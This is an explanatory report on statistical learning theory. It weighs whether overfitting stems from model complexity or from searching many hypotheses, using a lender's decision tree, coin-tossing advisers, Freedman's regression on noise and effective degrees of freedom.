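# Does overfitting come from complex hypotheses or from searching many of them?

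## The two explanations and their terms

Overfitting happens when a program learns a rule that fits its training data better than new data from the same source. A spam filter has overfitted if it sorts last month's mail perfectly but this month's badly. The problem occurs wherever people choose a rule by how well it did on past cases.

The usual explanation is that overfitting comes from complexity. "High complexity models are notorious in machine learning for overfitting," writes Schmidt (2023) in *Testing for Overfitting*. A rule with many parts has room to fit accidents in one batch of data that a rule with few parts cannot. A rival explanation is that overfitting comes from comparing many rules. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave an early version in 1978, and Pedro Domingos, David Jensen and Paul Cohen developed it around 2000. A program that scores thousands of rules on the same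 data and keeps the best will probably keep one that scored well by luck, whether the rules are long or short. On this view, complex rules appear to cause overfitting because programs that consider them usually consider a great many rules.

Some of this disagreement is about facts and some of it is about words, so the words need fixing before anything else.

### A lender's decision tree

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans. Each record holds ten yes-or-no facts about the borrower (owns a home, has missed a payment before, and so on) and whether the borrower defaulted. To predict default for new applicants, the lender uses a program that builds a decision tree from these records. In a decision tree, each answer leads to another question or to an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds a prediction. One particular tree, with its questions and predictions filled in, is a *hypothesis*.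 The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses the program's format allows it to output. Here, it is every tree that reaches a prediction for any applicant after at most three questions.

The *training error* of a tree is the share of the 1,000 loans it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the share it would get wrong, on average, among new loans from the same source. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the standard notation: S is the sample of past loans, D is the unknown distribution that generates loans old and new, and h is a hypothesis. Then

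L_S(h) = (number of loans in S that h gets wrong) / (number of loans in S)

L_D(h) = probability that h gets a fresh loan from D wrong

and the *generalization gap* is L_D(h) − L_S(h). If the lender's tree gets 120 of the 1,000 loans wrong and would get 17% of new ones wrong, its training error is 12%, its true error 17%, and its gap 5 percentage points.

Nobody can calculate the true error, because nobody knows D. The lender can estimate it with a *held-out set*, say 500 further loans that the program never uses while it learns. The held-out loans give an unbiased estimate and the training loans do not, for a reason that both explanations accept. If a hypothesis is fixed in advance, the law of large numbers implies that its error on a sample approaches its true error as the sample grows. But a learning program, as Sterkenburg points out, can select different hypotheses depending on the data.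 The lender's program used the training loans to choose the tree, so the tree was not fixed before being tested on them. The same problem arises with the held-out set if the lender tries many settings of the program and keeps whichever does best on the 500 loans. The lender has then used those loans to choose the tree, and the gap to watch is true error minus error on them.

### Three things people call overfitting

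Many writers use "overfitting" to mean a large generalization gap. Jensen (1997), in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, used it to mean "unnecessary structure that reflects nothing more than random variation" in the sample, and he and Cohen kept that usage later. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, compares a program's output with what the program could have produced instead. His example of overfitting is a program that outputs a classifier with 100% accuracy on training data and 50% on test data, when it could have output one with 75% on both.

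Useless structure doesn't always make a model less accurate. Suppose borrowers in one leaf of the lender's tree have a true default rate of 50%, and the program splits the leaf by whether the borrower's phone number ends in an even digit, predicting default for even numbers and repayment for odd ones. The tree is still wrong about half of these borrowers, as it was before the split. If the true default rate had been 30%, the same split would have raised the error in that leaf from 30% to 50%. Jensen's wording allows for both cases. He says that overfitting can reduce accuracy, but that it always produces a model that misleads its users and takes more room to store and run.

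A rule with a wider gap can also have a lower true error, and this distinction matters more for the rest of the report. Suppose 20% of borrowers default. The rule "nobody defaults", written down before anyone opens the files, has a true error of 20%, a training error close to 20% and a gap of about zero. The tree has a training error of 12% and a true error of 17%, so searching for it produced a better rule even though it widened the gap to five points.

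Search can also widen the gap between training error and true error without changing the true error. Suppose the program scores sixty trees, each with a true error of exactly 20%, and their scores vary independently. On 1,000 loans, the lowest training error among the sixty will be about 17%. That figure understates the tree's true error, but the tree is no worse than the other fifty-nine. The search does harm in Domingos's sense only when the lucky tree displaces a rule with a lower true error. This is called *oversearching*, where a wider search yields a hypothesis with higher true error than a narrower search would have.

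Showing that search inflates training scores isn't enough to show that it makes predictions worse, but people arguing about overfitting often infer the second from the first.

### What "complexity" might be measuring

"Complexity" is more ambiguous than "overfitting". People use it for, or confuse it with, at least four different numbers, and the lender's program shows how much those numbers can differ.

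Programs that grow decision trees are usually greedy. A greedy program tries every available question at the top of the tree, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest, and then does the same inside each branch without revising earlier choices. With ten facts and three levels, it scores 10 questions at the top, 9 in each of the two branches at the second level, and 8 in each of the four at the third, for a total of 60.

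| Quantity | What it counts | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the chosen hypothesis | parts of the one tree the program returns | 7 questions, 8 leaves |
| Size of the hypothesis class | trees the format allows | about 849 million ways to fill in a full three-level tree |
| Visited hypotheses | trees the program scored in this run | 60, most of them partly grown |
| Reachable hypotheses | trees it could have returned had the loans been different | far more than 60, at most the size of the class |

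Without the limit of three questions, a tree can assign any pattern of predictions to the 1,024 distinct borrower profiles that ten yes-or-no facts allow. The class then contains 2^1024 different rules, a number with 309 digits. The greedy program scores at most 2,036 questions, about thirty times as many as with the limit. Both counts measure what the program "considered", but removing the limit increases the number of rules far more than the number of questions scored.

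Abu-Mostafa identifies one of these confusions in *Learning From Data*, his lecture course at Caltech. When people think of simplicity, they think of a property of a single hypothesis, such as its length or the order of its polynomial, but the proofs use the simplicity of the whole class. A class can be complex even when each hypothesis in it is simple. Domingos gives the example of sign(sin(ax)), which outputs plus or minus according to the sign of a sine wave. Each hypothesis is simple by parameter count, since it has only one adjustable number, a. Yet the class as a whole can fit any labelling of an arbitrarily large set of suitably placed points, given the right choice of a.

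Reachable hypotheses are the least familiar of the four, and they need a separate name because a program can overfit while visiting very few hypotheses. Domingos describes a learner that memorizes its training data. If loan records are detailed enough that no two borrowers match, such a learner lists the exact profiles of past defaulters and predicts default only for those profiles. It is right about every training loan and misses every future defaulter, even if the data contain no noise. The program wrote down one rule without comparing any candidates, but a different pattern of defaults among the same 1,000 borrowers would have produced a different rule, so 2^1000 rules were within its reach. Whether this learner searched a lot therefore depends on whether we count the hypotheses it visited or the ones it could have reached.

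A learning program may also be unable to reach some hypotheses in its class. Domingos notes that standard tree programs cannot learn a tree with more leaves than there are training examples. The lender's unlimited class includes the full tree with 1,024 leaves, but these programs cannot learn that tree from 1,000 loans.

### Each explanation at its strongest

The *complexity explanation* is weak when applied to a single hypothesis but much stronger when applied to the class, which is the form Sterkenburg defends. A rich class contains a close fit to almost any sample, including samples in which default follows no pattern, so a close fit is poor evidence that the true error is low. A sparse class can fit few of the possible samples, so when one of its members does fit, its training error is probably close to its true error. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension,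 the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

Sterkenburg adds the condition that what the lender already knows about borrowers must limit how far the class shrinks. The guarantee is only that the result will be close to the best hypothesis *in the class*, and the best in a sparse class may be bad. For a given class and sample size, the basic guarantee adds the same allowance to every member's training error, whether the tree has two leaves or eight, so it gives no reason to prefer the smaller tree when both belong to the class.

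The plainest statement of the *search explanation* comes from Domingos, who claims that a learner that tries few hypotheses from a large class is less likely to overfit than one that tries more hypotheses from a smaller class. The relation between training error and true error depends on the procedure that chose the hypothesis, and the size of the class is only a rough guide to that procedure. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the mechanism with an example in which the complexity of each candidate plays no part. Someone must choose an archer for a competition and lets each candidate shoot once. Each poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye. With enough poor archers, one of them very likely will, and will be sent to the competition in place of a good one.

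Domingos (2000) concludes from this, in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, that the same hypothesis has different expected errors depending on how the program found it, a result he calls seemingly paradoxical. Suppose two lenders end up with the identical tree, and each reports 12% training error on the same loans. One copied the tree from an old credit manual and tested no others, while the other scored ten thousand trees and kept the best. The tree has only one true error, but the 12% is a less reliable estimate of it when the tree was chosen from ten thousand. Someone who knows both histories should therefore expect a true error above 12% from the second lender's report.

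The search explanation also needs a correction, which Seldin supplies. Overfitting from search depends on the "richness" of the set of candidates, as he calls it, rather than their number, because similar rules tend to fit the same data by chance. Sixty trees that disagree about only three borrowers count as little more than one tree. Seldin's richness is very close to Sterkenburg's idea of a rich class.

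Under both explanations, a good score means less when many different alternatives had a chance at it. They differ in which alternatives they count. Domingos argues that complexity-based methods effectively assume that the program searches its whole class, and so penalize large classes too heavily. The difference mostly disappears when a program does search its whole class, but few programs do.

The choice between the two explanations affects how to guard against overfitting. In *A Process-Oriented Heuristic for Model Selection*, Domingos (1998) divided existing defenses into those that set data aside for validation and those that penalize model complexity. He proposed a third kind, which computes a model's expected error from the search that led to it. In *Process-Oriented Estimation of Generalization Error* (1999), he argued that no evaluation is fully adequate without information about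 that search.

### Which razor is in dispute

The question is tied to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity, in which Domingos found two claims. The first, as quoted on the tutorial website Machine Learning Mastery, is that of two models with the same generalization error, we should prefer the simpler one "because simplicity is desirable in itself". Hardly anyone objects to this claim, since simpler models are easier to explain. A loan officer who has to explain a refusal, for example, can explain three questions more easily than three hundred.

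The other razor, the disputed one, is the claim that of two models with the same *training* error, the simpler will probably have the lower true error. It bears on overfitting because true error equals training error plus the gap. If two models have the same training error, the one with the smaller gap has the lower true error, so the razor holds exactly when simpler models tend to have smaller gaps. Domingos rejects it as a general law. His counterexamples include boosted ensembles, which combine many classifiers by weighted vote and can keep improving on new data as they grow, even after their training error has reached zero.

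The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes more bluntly in his notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) that the hope that simpler theories are likelier to be true "seems flat-out contradicted by experience". He prefers the philosopher Kevin Kelly's idea that an inquirer who always holds the simplest theory compatible with the evidence may reach the truth faster, whether or not the truth is simple. This idea fits neither of Domingos's razors, and Shalizi admits that the theorems behind it still use somewhat awkward definitions of "complexity" and "faster". Sterkenburg's defense of simplicity holds up against most of these objections, because it concerns classes, whereas the disputed razor compares individual models.

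### Where the predictions part

To test the explanations against each other one would like to change complexity and leave search alone, then do the reverse.

Complexity can be varied while the number of hypotheses searched stays fixed. Two programs each receive a list of sixty trees, drawn up before anyone saw the loans, with every prediction already filled in. One list holds trees with two leaves and the other holds trees with two hundred. Each program scores its sixty trees on the loans and returns the best. If the size of the hypothesis causes overfitting, the second program should show a wider gap between its tree's score on these loans and its score on new ones. The search explanation predicts equal gaps, so long as the trees on the two lists are about equally accurate and equally varied. The class version of the complexity explanation also predicts equal gaps, since each program can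 output only sixty trees.

The reverse test compares two programs that choose from the same class of three-level trees and both return trees with eight leaves. One is greedy and scores 60 questions, while the other scores all 849 million trees. Hypothesis size predicts equal gaps. The search explanation predicts a wider gap for the exhaustive program, but doesn't imply that its tree will be worse, because the 849 million trees may include a very good one that the greedy program missed. The class version gives both programs the same guarantee. Since that guarantee is only an upper bound, a gap far below it for the greedy program would be consistent with the theorem, but would show that class size was a poor estimate of the gap.

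The first test depends on using a tree "with every prediction already filled in." Real tree programs choose each leaf's prediction by majority vote of the loans in the data that land there. Even with its questions fixed in advance, a tree with two hundred leaves then has 2^200 possible versions, and the program picks one without scoring any others. A defender of the complexity explanation will say that this is a large model fitting noise without any search. A defender of the search explanation will answer that the majority votes are a shortcut for searching all 2^200 versions. If that answer is always allowed, it becomes hard to say what observation could count against the search explanation.

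## How picking the best of many scores inflates the winner

The search explanation is easiest to examine when a program scores every candidate on a finite list, because then nobody disputes which alternatives to count. David Jensen and Paul Cohen studied this case in 2000 and argued that a routine inside most learning programs, which they call a multiple comparison procedure, causes overfitting and two other faults. As *Data Snooping, Dredging and Fishing* (Jensen, 2000) describes it, the program generates several items, scores each one on a sample of data, and selects the item with the maximum score. An item can be a whole hypothesis or part of one, such as a question that might go into the lender's tree.

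### Thirty coin-tossing advisers

Their example is an investor looking for an adviser who can predict whether the stock market will rise or fall each day. The investor watches a candidate for 14 days and requires at least 11 correct predictions. A fraud who guesses by tossing a coin is equally likely to produce any of the 2^14 = 16,384 sequences of right and wrong predictions, and 364 + 91 + 14 + 1 = 470 of them contain at least 11 right ones. The fraud passes with probability 470/16,384, or 0.0287, so the test is fairly strict for one candidate.

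Now suppose the investor watches n frauds and hires the best. Let p be the chance that any one of them reaches the required score x. If they guess independently, all n fall short with probability (1 − p)^n, so

Pr(best score ≥ x) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one guesser has a probability of p = 0.0287 of getting at least 11 of 14 days right, the probability that the best guesser does so is 0.253 among ten and 0.583 among thirty. Eleven correct days are therefore decent evidence of skill when there is only one candidate, but almost useless as evidence when they are the best score among thirty. To keep the risk of hiring a fraud below 5% with thirty candidates, the investor would have to require at least 13 correct days out of 14.

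The Stanford teaching page *Data snooping* has a simulation that checks the formula, using 100 cases and 40 predictors unrelated to the outcome. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 5% as significant. The smallest p-value fell below 5% in 83 of 100 repetitions. The formula gives 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, and a four-point difference is well within chance for 100 repetitions.

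The winner's score is also misleading on average. A coin-tosser gets 7 days out of 14 right on average. The best of ten averages 9.8 and the best of thirty averages 10.7, yet each of these winners will average 7 over the next 14 days. This happens even though every individual score is an unbiased estimate, and the proof doesn't assume coin tosses or independence. Let X_i be the score of item i and μ_i its true merit, with E[X_i] = μ_i. The highest score is at least X_j for every j, so its expected value is at least the largest μ_j. The winner's true merit cannot exceed that largest μ_j, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its merit. It is strictly higher on average if the top score sometimes goes to an item that isn't the best.

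In practice, the number of comparisons, n, may be hard to find out. An analyst who tests a single well-known trading rule on old stock prices is relying on earlier comparisons, because traders have already dropped the rules that did badly on those prices. Jensen reports that the economist Halbert White and colleagues tested trading rules published in 1986 on data from 1987 to 1996 and found that the rules did not differ significantly from holding cash. White's group also studied "calendar effects", supposed patterns tied to the day of the week or the month of the year. After correcting for nearly 9,500 possible effects, they concluded that no calendar rule could beat the market index from 1897 to 1996.

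### One routine, three faults

The same arithmetic applies inside a tree program. Suppose the program scores attributes, such as home ownership, by chi-square, a measure of association that averages about 1 when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated. If no attribute is related to the class to be predicted and the scores are independent, the best of ten attributes averages about 3.8 and the best of thirty about 5.6. The usual 5% significance threshold for two yes-or-no variables is 3.84, so on average the best of ten unrelated attributes scores just below the threshold and the best of thirty scores well above it.

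If the program uses that threshold to decide whether to grow the tree, it will overfit. In *Overfitting Explained* (1997), Cohen and Jensen had already described this as a comparison with the wrong reference distribution, because the program picks the best of several components and then tests it as though it were the only one. At the top of the lender's tree, the program has ten questions to choose from. If defaults followed no pattern and the ten scores were independent, the best question would still pass a 5% test with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The program then chooses the best question again in each branch. Jensen notes that such programs grow large trees even on random data. He also found that trees improved when the pruning test allowed for the number of comparisons, which he took as evidence that multiple testing is an important cause of overfitting.

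The second fault Jensen and Cohen describe is attribute selection error, which arises when a program tries more splits on some attributes than on others. Suppose the lender's records include income as a number. The program can split borrowers at any of thirty income levels, and it compares the best of those splits with the only possible split on home ownership. If the thirty scores were independent and neither attribute mattered, the best income score would average about 5.6 and the home-ownership score about 1. The program could therefore easily choose an income split with no predictive value over a home-ownership split with some.

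The same thing can happen between families of hypotheses. A program might compare the best of ten short rules with the best of a thousand long ones. Because there are more long rules, their top score is higher by luck alone, and the program picks a long rule more often than merit warrants. This is Jensen and Cohen's account of oversearching. It is the least secure of the three accounts, for a reason that can't be seen in examples made of pure noise.

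### What shrinks the inflation

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes independent scores, but real candidates are rarely independent. Splitting borrowers at an income of 30,000 or at 31,000 puts nearly everyone on the same side, so the two splits tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, all candidates have equal true merit, and every pair of scores has correlation r. Each score is then the sum of a part common to all of them and a part of its own. The common part shifts every score equally and averages zero, so it doesn't inflate the winner's score on average. The inflation comes only from the separate parts, whose standard deviation is √(1 − r) times that of the whole score. At r = 0.9, the best of a thousand candidates is inflated about as much as the best of four independent ones.

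Jensen relates that the economist Edward Leamer showed the panel a correlation of 0.927 between a stock index, adjusted for the size of the economy, and the number of Americans aged 45 to 50, from 1946 to 1997. This was the highest correlation among 16 age ranges, but picking the highest probably explains only part of it. The numbers of people in neighbouring age ranges rise and fall nearly together, so the 16 ranges amount to far fewer than 16 independent tries. Two slowly drifting series also often correlate strongly by chance, even without a search.

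More data also reduces the inflation, because the noise in a measured error rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For a tree with a true error of 20%, the measured error on 1,000 loans has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is why the best of sixty such trees appears to have an error of 17%. On 100,000 loans the standard error is a tenth as large, and the best tree would look about 0.3 points better than it is.

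Jensen describes results in which unnecessary structure in trees increased with the size of the training set. A significance test at the 5% level lets through 5% of useless splits at any sample size, because the threshold tightens exactly as fast as the noise shrinks. A larger sample also leaves more branches with enough cases to split again, so the program chooses a best split more times. The tree therefore ends up with more useless splits, though each does less damage to accuracy.

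Inflation also fades when one candidate is far better than the others. An adviser who is right on 90% of days will beat all of thirty coin-tossers outright about 84% of the time, and selection adds little bias to the score of a candidate who nearly always wins. The bias is worst when many candidates are about equally good, because luck then decides which one wins.

### Freedman's regression on noise

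The statistician David Freedman gave the best-known demonstration in 1983, using linear regression rather than trees. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, called one column the outcome, and used the other 50 to predict it. Then, as many researchers do with real data, he dropped every predictor with a p-value above 25% and refitted the regression on the same rows using the remaining predictors.

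Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times and got these averages:

| | All 50 predictors | Predictors that survived the screen |
|---|---|---|
| R², the share of variation the regression fits | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic, about 1 when no predictor matters | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

In a similar simulation in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), R² after screening was somewhat higher, centred on about 0.37, and the F test was also no longer valid.

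Before the screen, the R² is 0.50 even though the data are pure noise. The F test allows for all fifty fitted coefficients and correctly shows no significant relationship. After the screen, the test allows only for the dozen or so predictors that survived, as if Freedman had named them before seeing the data. The smaller model is then the convincing one by the usual standards, so anyone who judged the risk of overfitting by the number of terms in the final equation would trust the wrong regression.

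The example also lets us hold model size fixed and vary only the search. In the idealized case where the fifty columns are exactly uncorrelated, R² is the sum of fifty separate contributions. About a quarter of the predictors pass the screen, but they account for about 72% of R² because they have the largest chance associations. The table gives average squared errors as multiples of the outcome's variance, with the fresh outcomes drawn at the same predictor values.

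| Predictors in the regression | Error on the data used | Error on fresh outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 12 or 13, chosen in advance | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| 12 or 13, chosen by the screen | 0.64 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| All 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

For regressions of the same size, choosing the predictors by their scores nearly triples the gap, which is good evidence for the search explanation. But the full regression, which involves no selection, has the widest gap of all. Screening the predictors even gave better predictions than the full regression, though it made the significance test worthless.

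William Knecht, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, ran into the same problem with real data. He had studied whether pilots would take off in bad weather, with about sixty possible predictors for each group of thirty pilots. He had followed a common rule of thumb that allows one predictor in the final model for every ten cases, but he began to doubt that this was enough protection. *Pilot Willingness to Take Off Into Marginal Weather, Part II* (Knecht, 2005) describes how he replaced the predictors with random numbers and ran the analysis again. On the first attempt, a model with three random predictors classified 27 of 30 imaginary pilots correctly. Over 100 further runs, models with two predictors and a constant averaged 83% correct. Always predicting "no takeoff" would have scored 70%, so the inflation was about 13 points, even though the models satisfied the rule of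 thumb.

Knecht distinguishes *antecedent* overfitting, caused by too many candidate predictors, from *postcedent* overfitting, caused by too many predictors in the final model. He reports that the statistics textbooks he and his colleagues knew discussed only the postcedent kind. His simulations were small, and he loosened the program's entry criterion so that more runs would yield a model. Still, the simulations show that limiting the size of the final model does not prevent antecedent overfitting.

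Selection exaggerates real effects as well. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated 40 cases in which one variable had a weak true effect of 0.05 and seven others had none. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables according to their p-values. When the procedure kept the weak variable, its average estimated effect was 0.168, more than three times the true value, because the procedure mostly kept it when chance had made it look stronger. Counting unnecessary terms would not have revealed this problem, since the variable belonged in the model. In a separate test with twenty pure-noise variables, the 95% confidence intervals for selected variables contained the true value only 41.9% of the time.

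### Does a longer search make the choice worse?

In the adviser and chi-square examples, all the candidates are equally worthless, so picking the luckiest one is no worse than picking any other.

A test of whether longer searches lead to worse choices needs candidates that differ in merit. Suppose each candidate's true merit comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t². Its score is the true merit plus independent noise with variance s². Scores then have variance t² + s². Write m for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables, which is 1.54 for n = 10 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winner's expected score is

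√(t² + s²) · m

A high score is partly merit and partly luck. For normal variables, the expected merit of a candidate with a given score is t²/(t² + s²) times that score. The winner's expected true merit is therefore

t²/√(t² + s²) · m

and the difference between the two, the expected gap, is s²/√(t² + s²) · m. Here are the values for t = 1 and s = 2, which can stand for percentage points of accuracy above the average candidate:

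| Candidates scored | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true merit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

The gap grows with the search, as the search explanation predicts, but so does the winner's true merit. The top scorer among a thousand candidates has, on average, a more inflated score than the top scorer among ten, and is also a better candidate. In this model, that holds however noisy the scores are, as long as t is above zero. More search brings diminishing returns, because m grows slowly (it is only about 4.9 for a million candidates).

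Jensen and Cohen's account of oversearching therefore needs a further condition. If the ten short rules and the thousand long ones have merits drawn from the same distribution, and their scores are equally noisy, the program should pick the rule with the highest score. Marking down the long rules because there are more of them would make the choice worse.

A longer search can do harm if the later candidates are worse on average. With t = 1 and s = 2 as before, suppose the program scores ten candidates from the original pool and then a thousand more whose average merit is two points lower. One of the later thousand wins nearly nine times in ten. The overall winner's expected merit is about −0.3, compared with 0.69 if the program had stopped at ten. Freedman's regression has the same structure. Using no predictors was the best option because every noise variable made predictions worse, but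 inflated scores led to noise variables being selected anyway.

Noisier scores can also lower the winner's expected merit. Suppose the later thousand are as good on average as the first ten, but their scores have three times the noise, s = 6 instead of 2. The winner almost always comes from the thousand, and its expected merit is 0.53, below the 0.69 expected when choosing from the first ten alone. Long rules in real data often fit this description. A rule with six conditions may apply to only five past borrowers, and if all five repaid, its perfect record is very little evidence that the rule is good.

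In both cases a program could avoid the harm by adjusting the scores, but the right adjustment depends on the average merit and the noise of each group, not on the number of candidates. In the normal model, a candidate with a given score has the same expected merit whether it beat nine rivals or 999. Domingos's two lenders report the same 12% training error for the same tree after searches of very different lengths. If both drew their trees from the same known pool, they should discount the 12% equally. Domingos's conclusion that the longer search deserves less trust therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that the tree in the old credit manual came from a better pool than the ten thousand trees the other lender tried.

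People rarely know the pool the candidates came from, though, and a very long list usually means that nobody had much reason to believe in most of them. Freedman's warning, which Lukacs and colleagues quote, concerned "a large number of unrelated variables and no clear a priori specifications". The length of the list may then be a fair clue to the average quality of the candidates. But this makes the number of hypotheses a proxy for their quality, just as complexity, under the search explanation, is a proxy for the number of hypotheses searched.

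## How one flexible model fits noise

The search explanation works well for a program that scores a list of candidates and keeps the best. But the memorizing learner that Domingos describes, in effect a lookup table, overfits without scoring a list. Suppose the lender uses such a table to predict how many days late a borrower will pay. Each borrower's lateness is the true average for people with the same profile, plus noise with variance s². The program stores every past borrower's lateness and repeats the stored figure for a new borrower with the same profile.

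From here on, error means the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The table's training error is zero. Its expected error on a new borrower is 2s², because the stored figure contains the old borrower's noise and the new outcome contains its own. A program that predicted the true averages would have an expected error of s².

### Regression solved by formula

Linear regression behaves in the same way as a lookup table, which is a cruder learner. It predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of p predictors, and the least-squares method picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the training error. If X is the table of predictors, with n rows and p columns, and y is the list of outcomes, the coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The program computes this once, without trying alternatives.

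We can calculate the gap exactly. The outcomes are y = μ + ε, where μ holds the true averages and ε is independent noise with variance s². The fitted values are the closest point to y that any choice of coefficients can produce. The points the coefficients can produce form a flat p-dimensional space inside the n-dimensional space of possible outcomes, and a projection, H, maps y to the closest one. We assume for now that μ lies in the flat space, so H leaves μ unchanged and the fitted values are μ + Hε.

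Noise has an expected squared length of s² in each of the n dimensions. The projection keeps p of them, so Hε has expected squared length s²p, and the part left over has s²(n − p). That leftover part is exactly what the regression fails to fit in the training data. Dividing by n gives

expected training error = s²(1 − p/n)

Now take fresh outcomes at the same inputs, with new noise ε*. The prediction misses them by ε* − Hε. The two pieces are independent, so their expected squared lengths add up to s²n + s²p, and

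expected error on fresh outcomes = s²(1 + p/n)

gap = 2s²p/n

With n = 100 cases, p = 20 predictors and s² = 1, the training error is 0.8 and the error on fresh outcomes is 1.2, a gap of 0.4. The true coefficients would have an error of 1 on both, so the fitted coefficients have an error 0.2 lower on the training data and 0.2 higher on fresh outcomes. With p = 50, the same formulas give errors of 0.50 and 1.50, the figures for Freedman's full regression on noise.

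If the predictors cannot express the true averages, the misfit adds the same amount to both errors, so the gap between them doesn't change. The error is somewhat larger on entirely new cases, where the inputs are new too. For normally distributed predictors with mean zero, it is s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), or about 1.25 here.

This example is the strongest case for the complexity explanation. The program tried only one hypothesis, and the number of adjustable coefficients gives the gap exactly, whereas most theory gives only an upper limit. But the gap comes from adjusting all twenty coefficients to fit this sample, not from the complexity of the finished equation. Twenty coefficients copied from an old manual would have an expected gap of zero on these data.

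### Is the formula a search?

A defender of the search explanation can reply, as with the majority votes in a tree's leaves, that the formula is a shortcut for scoring every possible set of twenty coefficients and keeping the best. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) likewise describes training as selecting one rule from a large family after looking at the data.

The reply is mathematically sound, since the minimum is the same however a program finds it. It also explains why the fitted coefficients look better than the true ones, because the true coefficients were among the candidates and another set happened to fit the data better. But the defender can no longer measure the search by counting hypotheses. There are infinitely many candidates whether the model has one coefficient or twenty, yet the gap is twenty times as wide with twenty.

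A usable count includes only hypotheses that differ enough to matter. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use a grid to count them. If the coefficient vector has d dimensions and length at most B, a grid of (2B√(dn))^d points is enough to put one within 1/√n of every hypothesis. Their bound on the gap depends on the logarithm of that number, d·log(2B√(dn)). So applying the search explanation to regression produces a measure that is close to the number of parameters.

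If "search" means the hypotheses a program actually tries, least squares refutes the search explanation, because it can overfit while computing only one fit. If "search" means all the hypotheses the program could have returned, the search and complexity explanations agree about ordinary regression, so no such regression can favour either.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients, which pulls them all towards zero. Its effect on overfitting is hard to explain by either the number of parameters or the range of reachable hypotheses. Suppose the twenty predictors are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and scaled to length one, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Every coefficient is then half its least-squares value, and the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The equation still has twenty coefficients, and the program could still return any set of values for them, but the output now changes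 half as much when the data change.

### Measuring how closely a fit follows noise

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a measure of exactly this in 1986. The *effective degrees of freedom* of a fitting procedure are

df = (1/s²) × the sum over all cases of Cov(fitted value, outcome)

The covariance for a case is positive if its fitted value tends to be high when its outcome happens to be high. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give a short proof that this sum determines the gap. On a fresh outcome, the expected squared error is s² plus the expected squared distance between the fitted value and the true average. On the training outcome it is the same quantity minus twice the covariance, because the fitted value has moved part of the way towards that outcome's noise. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the cases gives

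gap = 2s² × df / n

The result holds for any fitting procedure if the noise is independent with equal variance and the fresh outcomes occur at the same inputs. For least squares, df is p. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) shows that df is n/k for a program that averages the outcomes of the k nearest cases. A lookup table is the case k = 1, so its df is n.

The measure also counts the extra fitting that comes from comparing candidates. When the predictors are orthonormal and the outcomes are pure noise, a regression on one predictor named in advance has 1 degree of freedom, because the summed covariance equals the mean of a chi-square variable, which here is 1. If a program tries thirty predictors and keeps the one that fits best, the sum equals the mean of the *largest* of thirty such variables, about 5.6. Thirty unrelated attributes in a tree program gave the same figure. The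 final equation has one coefficient, but it follows noise as closely as a regression on five or six predictors named in advance.

Here is how several procedures compare for n = 100 and s² = 1:

| Procedure | Fitted numbers in the result | Effective degrees of freedom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 coefficients copied from a manual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One noise predictor, named in advance | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
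| One noise predictor, the best of 30 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.11 |
| Ridge regression on 20 predictors, as above | 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Least squares on 20 predictors | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Freedman's regression after the screen | 12 or 13 | 36 | 0.72 |
| Lookup table | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |

Of the 36 degrees of freedom in Freedman's screened regression, 12 or 13 come from estimating coefficients and the other 23 or 24 from choosing which predictors to keep.

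### What a search costs

In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Ryan Tibshirani (2014) called that second part *search degrees of freedom*. He studied best-subset selection, which searches all subsets of the predictors and fits the chosen ones by least squares, with a penalty for each predictor used. In a simulation with 20 cases and 10 correlated predictors, the method kept just under three predictors on average but used about nine degrees of freedom.

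Tibshirani also derived an exact formula for the degrees of freedom that search adds when the predictors are orthonormal. With 100 predictors and pure noise, search adds the most, nearly 50, when the method keeps about 32 predictors. This is a problem for measuring search by counting subsets. There are about 700 times as many subsets of size 50 as of size 32, yet by the same formula search adds fewer degrees of freedom at size 50, about 43. Tibshirani admits that he has no fully satisfying intuitive explanation.

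A strong signal can nearly eliminate the degrees of freedom added by searching. When ten of the hundred predictors had large true effects, eight times the noise, searching for the best ten added almost none, because practically every sample led to the same ten. Selecting five used more than 30 degrees of freedom, because many different groups of five fitted about equally well and noise determined which one was selected. The same hundred predictors were available in both cases, and the effect of searching depended on how easily a different sample would have changed the selection.

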